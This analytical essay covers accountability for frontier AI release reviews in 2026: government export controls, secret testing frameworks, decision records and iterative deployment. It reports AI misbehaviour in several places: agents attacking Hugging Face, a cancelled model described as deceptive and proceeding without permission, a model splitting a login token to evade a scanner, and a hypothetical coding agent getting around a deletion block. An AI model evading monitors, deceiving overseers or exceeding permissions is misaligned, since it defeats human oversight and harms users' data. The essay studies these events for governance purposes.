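Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had weaker safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who used the models, since they could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

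The underlying model stayed the same, and the main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

In a letter described by DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their tests.

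The promises may have mattered more than the classifier. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why their weakness justified a worldwide withdrawal.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The public therefore knows CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic, the company under review.

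### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" capabilities.

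OpenAI complied. On June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. The company accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release while the government worked out a repeatable process.

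CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. In an interview that day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the company had altered its plans as a result. The review delayed the release by only 13 days. Its benefit to the public is harder to judge because the government published no findings.

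The government and OpenAI also disagreed about who had made the decision. OpenAI said it had received a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies (*Scoop*, 2026). If a model later causes harm, the company could point out that federal experts had tested it and raised no objection, while the officials could answer that they had never approved anything.

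The review also missed a more immediate danger. In the week of the public launch, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, and most of those agents were copies of an unreleased research model. Because officials were checking what customers might do with GPT-5.6, they had little reason to ask how OpenAI was supervising a different model internally.

### A voluntary framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, ten days before the order to Anthropic. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in several steps:

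1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

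The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still be within the terms of the order. The period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as running up to the public release, which may come later.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. But this statement limits only that section, not the powers that the Commerce Department has, or believes it has, under export control law, which the department used against Anthropic.

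Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had already made the case at greater length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when it is released to the public. No single step amounts to a license, but companies that have seen what happened to Anthropic will treat officials' requests as orders.

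Some conservatives and libertarians agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as the start of an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the order de facto licensing.

Later remarks by Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, support Conner's argument. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Michael said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate." Anthropic faces an explicit threat, because Lutnick made the availability of its models depend on whether it keeps its promises about future models.

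The best evidence against Conner would be a company that refused a review, released its model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders might not recognize such a case, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say whether one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out. OpenAI chose to disclose in September that it had submitted Astra for review.

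### The case for secrecy

The administration finished the framework by the start of August. On August 4 it told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that other companies would not volunteer for a process they knew nothing about.

Three days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued four federal agencies to get it. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but the critic Gary Marcus judged that they revealed very little (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity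 of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the program.

On October 30 the government withheld all the records it had found on its AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that there were 30 records, totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The refusal came despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

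The government gave three legal grounds for withholding the framework. The first protects classified national security information, the second covers material that another law makes secret, and the third mainly protects internal advice and deliberation. The White House had already argued that security tests could contain classified information.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power company's network might teach an attacker how to do it. If foreign intelligence services knew which models had crossed the NSA's threshold, they would also know which ones were most worth stealing.

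These reasons do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker learns little from a deadline, an appeals procedure or the program's legal authority. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials must protect some details, but argues that they could redact these and publish the definitions and criteria. The White House also weakened its case when a spokesperson said of unclassified material, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The remark expresses a preference for privacy but does not explain how publication would cause harm.

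The claim about internal deliberation is also open to challenge. Such claims normally protect advice that officials exchange before settling on a policy, but the government has treated the framework as finished and has briefed companies on it.

### Who holds the reviewer to account?

In Bovens's terms, the government needs a forum to answer to, and Congress is the most obvious one. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo questioned Lutnick about the order to Anthropic in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), and several senators later asked about the framework. But a letter from individual lawmakers does not compel an answer. A committee could issue a subpoena, but that normally requires the support of the majority party, which in 2026 was the president's party.

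Courts have more power, but few people can bring a case. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so plaintiffs have to rely on narrower arguments like this one. The executive order on AI security also creates no rights that a company can enforce, so if officials kept a model for 60 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

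The companies know most about how the reviews work, but they have reasons to keep quiet. On June 12, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It said the order did not meet this standard. By June 30, it was describing a "constructive resolution." It still called for binding rules but no longer criticized the order directly. Anthropic may have been satisfied with the outcome, but it also needed the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

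Responsibility is also divided within the government, so the problem of many hands applies to agencies as it does to testers and executives. The NSA decides which models the framework covers, three other departments and agencies helped write it, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, CAISI ran tests, and Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

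Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules the public would have no list of partners to check. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and does not conclude that the government should lose the power to intervene. Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

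### Other reviewers on offer in late 2026

By December 2026, companies and lawmakers had put forward three other kinds of outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators about as much access as their own employees have. Reuters reported that six companies, including these two, had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

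| Reviewer | What it sees | Who pays | Can it stop a release? | Are its reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers under the voluntary framework | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | The government, with staff and computing power from companies | Not under the framework, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | No |
| Evaluators with employee-level access | Internal models and systems | Depends on the agreement | No | Largely, under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI |
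| Auditors under the White House Accord | Depends on the contract and on standards still to come | The company that hires them | Only if the company agrees | Unclear so far |
| A regulator under the MONITOR Act | Evaluations of models awaiting approval | Presumably taxpayers | Yes | Depends on what Congress enacts |

The evaluators with employee-level access are the most likely to notice a problem like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, because they can see models that never reach the public. They are also the only reviewers in the table with a published right to report unfavorable findings, at least in Apollo's case. But they depend on the company for access, so even an evaluator that takes no fee has a reason to be tactful if it wants companies to keep inviting investigators, as METR found when it reviewed the attack.

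Auditors have a more familiar weakness, since the company chooses and pays them. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but they check accounts against detailed public standards and can lose their licenses. The White House has promised the first minimum standards for companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the Accord's auditors are due. Until those standards are issued, these auditors, like those under California's new audit law, can judge a company only by its own rules.

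Schildkraut (2026), in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, raises the possibility that the Accord will affect what the law expects of a careful developer. Plaintiffs in negligence cases, such as the families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, could then cite a voluntary promise as evidence of what the developer should have done.

The MONITOR Act would give a regulator a formal veto over releases, which other reviewers lack. A regulator that had to approve a release could not later say that the company alone had decided. Two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which would leave the regulator wide discretion. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside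 the companies so that officials could watch internal testing as well as public launches. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

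## Proposals for a decision record written before release

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and the families suing over GPT-4o hope to reconstruct the 2024 launch decision from old messages. Two proposals from 2026 would have companies document such decisions before acting on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of who decided, on what evidence and over whose objections. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want proof that the person who signs a safety argument understands it.

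### A named owner and two versions of the record

Under the scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues published in October, every consequential decision has a decision owner, a named person with authority over it who can explain it afterwards. A committee or a job title does not count. Before the company acts, it records:

- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision, and what they said;
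- who decided;
- whether the company could still stop or undo the decision.

The decision record names the person who owns the decision, and someone later adds what happened. The owner must be senior enough to be held accountable, and the company must not replace the owner to hide who was responsible. The pay and promotion of the person who challenges the decision must not depend on it going ahead. The record must also show whether the owner accepted the challenge, overrode it or ignored it.

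A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so the scheme also covers earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. OpenAI's on-call staff made one such decision on June 27, when they advised that the test involving the message board did not need to stop. A record would have shown what they knew and who accepted their advice. But the paper leaves each sector to define a consequential decision, and a company that defined the term broadly could produce so many trivial records that the important ones would be hard to find.

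The full record would go to a supervisor, an independent team inside the laboratory with outside funding and the power to halt certain actions. The public would get a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Only the supervisor would see the evidence and the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object more safely. The summary would still name an owner who overrode a warning. The company could withhold other details only if it stated why and for how long.

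No laboratory has such a supervisor yet. For now, the paper proposes only that companies publish a summary, which each can do alone. A later contract, and eventually legislation, would establish the supervisor. Until then, nobody outside a company could check its summary against the full record.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. They argue for the scheme mostly by analogy with older institutions, including Toyota's andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line without punishment. They concede that these analogies are not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

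### Time to build and time to check

Under the scheme, laboratories would also publish two figures for each new generation of model. "Time to build" is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it fixed in advance.

Suppose a company builds one model in 120 days and reviewers check it in 40. The company builds the next in 60 days, but reviewers need 75 days to check it. If the company immediately starts a third model and works at the same pace, it will finish building that model 15 days before the reviewers finish checking the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that a company carries forward in this way "review debt."

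Checking does not have to be faster than building, and a short review can be excellent, so the figures are only a warning sign. The paper therefore also proposes that each laboratory publish, in advance, a rule for what reviewers must complete before the next step. This would help to test OpenAI's claim that automation explains its shorter safety reviews, by showing whether software completed the same review in less time or staff skipped part of it.

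A company could start the building clock late or define the review too narrowly. The paper therefore proposes that the supervisor run both clocks and that an independent body define what counts as a complete review.

### Proving that the signer understands

Barrett and colleagues, writing in August 2026, think a good safety case is no longer fair evidence that its writers understood the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent argument that nobody has thought through.

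The proposed remedy has two parts. Experts first prepare an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available knowledge is good enough for the decision. It traces the safety argument back to evidence, compares it with what other fields know, and lists the simplifications that are false but "true enough" to be useful.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, whose central claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and why the company is considering this decision and not an alternative. For example, an executive might know everything about whether a model is safe to sell to the public on Friday without having asked whether to start with 50 customers.

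For each subject, the decision-maker has to show an ability to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The sample tests are practical:

- Explain the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions.
- Find errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.
- Predict what would happen if, say, the number of human overseers halved. The expert keeps the proposed changes secret until the test.
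- Spend 90 minutes looking for new weaknesses in the system without automated help.

Nobody can master every part of a frontier model, so the statement allows "warranted deference." An executive may rely on a specialist, but has to say so and explain why the trust is justified. This could help with the problem of many hands, because it shows where one person relied on another's knowledge. The paper leaves open what happens when a chief executive defers to a technology chief, who defers to a research head, who defers to the safety engineers.

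The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn it, justify deferring to someone else, or not decide.

### What the two trials found

Four team members spent 12 weeks on the trials, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. The main trial was about RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, whose chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team played the experts and decision-makers.

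The team began with a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). That argument relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. RobotCorp's limit on acceptable harm was also much lower, at $10 million, whereas earlier reviewers had taken Google's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion.

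The team concluded that it could not justify the planned use. It limited the agent to product developers, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in safeguards. A comparison with British guidance on insider threats then revealed dangers the team had missed, such as the agent influencing employees or helping malicious ones.

The method therefore changed the decision, which is the best evidence for the method. This evidence is limited because people who designed or refined the method also ran the trial, and no second team worked on the same problem without it. The new controls were hypothetical, so the team had no evidence of whether they worked.

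In the other trial, the team only sketched an analysis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. They found that the method still applied, but an argument about systems nobody has built has to rely more on theory and indirect evidence than on measurements.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests of understanding, but nobody took them in either trial, so the trials did not show whether executives would pass or whether those who passed would make better decisions. One of the tests, which would check whether a decision-maker could revise the safety argument, was "not yet developed."

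Even so, drafting the statements exposed gaps in understanding. One team member claimed to understand the safety argument well enough to decide, then listed three things they did not fully grasp, all of which mattered to the decision. Under the method's rule, that person had more work to do before signing. They also warned that a persuasive argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

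Twelve weeks is too long for a company that decides within days. Such a company would have to build the Understanding Basis during training and leave only the tests for the end. Some of those tests take less than two hours, so executives could fit them in even when a decision is rushed.

### OpenAI's approval steps

OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards between the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to its account of November 18, 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, source code and internal systems. A review before internal deployment might therefore catch a danger that a review before public launch would miss.

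The company also said it had introduced safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the company's September guidelines for them covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

| | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Decision record | Personal Understanding Statement | Safety case |
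| Who answers for the decision | A named owner | The decision-maker who signs | The company, which writes of "our determinations" |
| What happens to doubts | The owner replies to objections, and the record shows how | The signer resolves them, justifies deferring to an expert or does not decide | Its Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations |
| Practical evidence so far | Analogies with other industries | Two trials, without the tests of understanding | Two training pauses and a cancelled release |

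OpenAI has the best evidence that its process can stop a release, because it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model was deceptive and sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would count the cancellation in OpenAI's favor. They say a credible account of who controls a model needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop the company has used or tested. OpenAI has also published a number: it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But Rosenbacke and colleagues give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a company that listens to warnings may seldom need an emergency stop.

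Outsiders also need to know what a model must do to pass. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post about an earlier review, objected that the public would learn nothing even if OpenAI followed its process perfectly, because it had never published the standard it applied. OpenAI's four new outside assessors may see more, since OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases.

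### A worked example

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has built a coding agent called Tern. It planned to launch on March 20 but now wants to launch on March 10. Its one-page record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Tern to all paying customers on March 10, ten days early |
| Owner | Maya Lindqvist, head of product; signed March 9 at 4:10 p.m. |
| Reason for the date | A rival launches on March 12, and the sales team expects to lose about 30 contracts by waiting |
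| Evidence | Tern passed every other planned test; in the file-handling test, it deleted nothing without permission in 140 of the 200 scenarios |
| Unfinished test | The other 60 scenarios, all involving drives that several people share; due March 14 |
| Objection, March 8 | A tester writes that the 140 results reveal little about shared drives, where one mistake could hurt a whole team, and asks to wait until March 14 |
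| Owner's reply | Launch now, but block deletions on shared drives until the test is finished |
| Evidence that the block works | Two engineers have read the code; nobody has tried to get around it |
| Can Larkfield undo the decision? | It can switch Tern off within an hour, but cannot restore customers' files |
| What would change the decision | Any unauthorized deletion in the remaining 60 scenarios |

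The tester is right that the 60 missing scenarios matter, because they are of a different kind from the 140 that were run. If all 200 had been random samples of the same kind of task, leaving out 60 would have mattered little. With no failures in 140, Larkfield could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below about 2.1 percent, and with none in 200, below about 1.5 percent. Lindqvist takes the objection seriously by blocking the risky function until the test is done. However, nobody has tried to get around the block, which might have taken an afternoon.

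Suppose that on March 11, Tern gets around the block by moving shared files to a temporary folder and emptying it, and a customer loses a week's work. A reviewer would find that Lindqvist disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the objection. She was at fault for replacing an unfinished test with an untested safeguard when she had time to test the safeguard, not for launching ten days early in itself. Larkfield might respond by requiring testers to attack any such safeguard before launch. The customer's claim for damages is a separate matter.

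If nothing goes wrong and Tern passes the remaining scenarios on March 14, the reviewer should still find the same fault, because Lindqvist knew no more on March 9 than in the first version. But the review might never happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start one after a serious outcome or a credible sign that the process had failed, and the sign might go unnoticed unless someone reads the record. A supervisor could address this by reading a random sample of records.

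The record could also clear her. Suppose Tern harms a customer through a billing error that no planned test covered and no colleague raised. The record would then show that her decision was reasonable, unless a careful developer would have looked for that error.

Reviewers may find it hard to ignore the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that volunteers rated the same medical decision more harshly when told the patient had died. Larkfield could reduce this bias by also giving a second reviewer the page among records of other launches, without revealing which launch ended badly.

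### Why US courts distrust later reasons

US courts already refuse to uphold a government agency's decision for reasons the agency did not rely on when it made the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a utility company's managers from converting stock they had bought during its reorganization. The commission had relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, which the Supreme Court found did not support the ban. The commission's lawyers then defended the ban on the basis of the commission's expertise, but the Court refused to consider an argument the commission had not relied on when it acted.

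The commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won at the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule therefore requires an agency to make its decisions for the reasons it gives, but does not stop it from reaching a particular result.

The court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation people brought to the United States as children. Its acting head gave brief reasons in 2017, and her successor added more in 2018 after a judge had found the first explanation inadequate. The Supreme Court set the decision aside by five votes to four, without considering the new reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that explanations given at the time of a decision let the public respond to the agency's actual reasons, give confidence that those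 reasons were not just convenient for litigation, and spare courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant for lawyers' arguments in court, not for explanations by the head of an agency.

The *Chenery* rule does not bind private companies, so OpenAI can offer a jury reasons that its executives never wrote down. It is still reasonable to be suspicious of reasons offered after the fact. OpenAI told the public that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy that would have triggered extra safeguards, and a dated record would show whether anyone relied on that reasoning before the launch. A contract or statute could adopt a version of the rule that lets an AI company defend a release only with reasons in its record. A milder version would admit later reasons but give them less weight.

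### Making the record hard to change

A date typed on a document is weak evidence of when it was written. A company can provide stronger evidence by calculating the document's hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character, and sending it to an outside time-stamping service. Anyone who later obtains the document can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the time-stamped one. The service never has to see the document, so this method also works for confidential documents.

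A hash does not prove the record is true. A dishonest company could timestamp one cautious version and one confident version and, after the launch, produce whichever looked better. A public register with one numbered entry per decision would prevent this. The company could also claim to have lost an embarrassing record, so it should deposit a full copy with an outsider such as the supervisor. The EU's AI Office already receives companies' explanations for their releases in model reports.

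Nobody should edit the record after the decision, but people must be able to add to it. If Lindqvist discovers on March 12 that the sales estimate was wrong, she should add a dated correction and leave the original visible. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI has recommended keeping AI agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can change them later. Write-once storage would also work for records of executives' decisions.

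Objections are the hardest part of the record to protect, because a manager who receives a warning can ask its author to soften it before it is entered. Employees should therefore be able to file separately time-stamped objections directly with the outside depositary. The public summary could give the number of objections without naming the employees who filed them.

A blank space for objections may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to speak. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a rule in the Babylonian Talmud that freed an accused person if every judge voted to convict, on the grounds that judges who all agreed had stopped looking for counterarguments. A company need not block every launch that nobody opposes, but it could assign someone to write the best case against each one.

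### Does having to explain a choice improve it?

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that expecting to justify a judgment improves it only under some conditions. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, care more about the decision process than the result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

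The timing of accountability matters for release decisions. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Warning participants that they would have to justify their verdict removed this bias only if the warning came before the evidence. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who had already committed to a position defended it more rigidly when they were held accountable.

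An executive who fills in the record the night before launch may justify the decision better without improving it. Larkfield should start the record when it plans the tests and add evidence and objections as they arise. People who report to the chief executive may simply conform if they know that the executive wants to launch, so writing the record for an outside supervisor should work better.

Later studies found limits to the advice to judge the process and ignore the outcome. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that people made better judgments in simple tasks when they were held accountable for their process rather than for the outcome. The advantage disappeared in more complex tasks, where people had to consider how several clues worked together.

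In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues reported a much longer test. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability, or to none. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, and those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning. However, accountability for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge.

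Forecasters in a tournament make many predictions and soon learn whether each was right. An executive who approves a few releases a year may never see the rare disaster that would expose a bad habit, so for catastrophic risks it still makes more sense to judge the process rather than the outcome. But the record could also include tournament-style forecasts of more common events. Lindqvist might estimate a 10 percent chance that Larkfield will have to restrict Tern within a month. After 50 such forecasts by different owners, the company would have some idea whose confidence to trust. None of these experiments involved AI executives with billions of dollars at stake, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

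### Defensive writing, lawyers and AI-generated text

People who expect criticism may choose whatever is easiest to defend. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson found that consumers who expected to justify a choice tended to be more drawn to compromise options, which are easy to explain but not necessarily better. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that too much personal exposure has this effect, and say that judging the process reduces it without eliminating it. At an AI company, a nervous owner might fill the record with ten tests that are unlikely to find problems and avoid the one that could.

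The page can also become advocacy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement its train driver gave after a collision. The Supreme Court refused to treat it as an ordinary business record because it was mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railroad. A release record will be more useful and more believable if staff need it for their work. For example, Larkfield's engineers can use the entry on what would change the decision to see when to switch Tern off.

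Reviewers can also discourage empty phrases by rejecting them. If Lindqvist had answered the tester with "risk noted and accepted," a reviewer would have been right to treat the objection as unanswered.

A company's lawyers may advise against recording objections because plaintiffs could obtain them, but plaintiffs can already obtain through discovery the emails and chat messages in which employees write their doubts. A record would add the company's answer, and whether that helped or hurt the company would depend on how careful it had been. Larkfield might ask its lawyers to write the record and then claim that it is confidential legal advice. That would offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Some managers will still move sensitive discussions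 to the telephone, which is another reason to let employees file objections themselves.

AI makes it easy to produce a record that nobody has thought about. A model could write the evidence summary, a mild objection and a persuasive reply in a minute, and the owner could sign without reading them. Using AI is not always careless, and Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that they drafted their paper with help from four AI systems. The danger is greater if the model under review, or a closely related one, helps write the case for release. Barrett and colleagues treated this as a risk in the RobotCorp trial, where the coding agent could in principle have manipulated the safety argument or made it too complicated for the decision-maker to follow.

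Their tests of understanding are a possible defense because an owner has to take them without automated help. For instance, the tester who objected could question Lindqvist about shared drives for 15 minutes before she signs. If she cannot explain why she expects the block to hold, she is not ready to sign.

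## The limits of judging a release afterwards

A good decision record lets outsiders judge a release fairly, but only after it has happened. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm the release can do before then. AI companies have a serious argument that releasing early and correcting mistakes is usually safer.

### The case for releasing first

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases systems in steps, watches how people use them and fixes what goes wrong. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first held back its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the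 current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. While a few employees were using it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. For instance, when a scanner stopped it from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, because each step could look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. An outside reviewer who relied on the old tests would probably have approved the model.

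But OpenAI's own staff found these faults while using a model that the company was monitoring and could switch off. The episode is good evidence for starting with limited, supervised use, but much weaker evidence for a quick public launch. Nobody had been monitoring the reasoning of the OpenAI agents that may have been behind the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face about their possible role on July 20, the same day it published its account.

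Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). When Hugging Face investigated the break-in in July, for example, the safeguards on leading US models blocked them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A rule that keeps strong models from defenders does little good if attackers already have them. Pachocki added, however, that the need for defenses must not become "an excuse for recklessness."

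The public also can't count on reviewers to be quick, independent and well informed. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published it. According to thezvi, OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra when its predecessor was less than a month old, so a month-long review of each version could have taken longer than the gap between them. Reviewers may also go easy on a company whose goodwill they need, or look in the wrong place, as officials did when they examined GPT-5.6 during the Hugging Face attack. A mistaken approval can be worse than no approval, because it reassures people who would otherwise have been careful.

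### Robinson's objection

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October 2026, after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken." He wrote that trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," and that those failures are growing as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

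OpenAI can hardly dispute the first point, since a company can learn from failures only after they happen. The disagreement is about how bad the worst failure could be. In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson compared AI with nuclear power and argued that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

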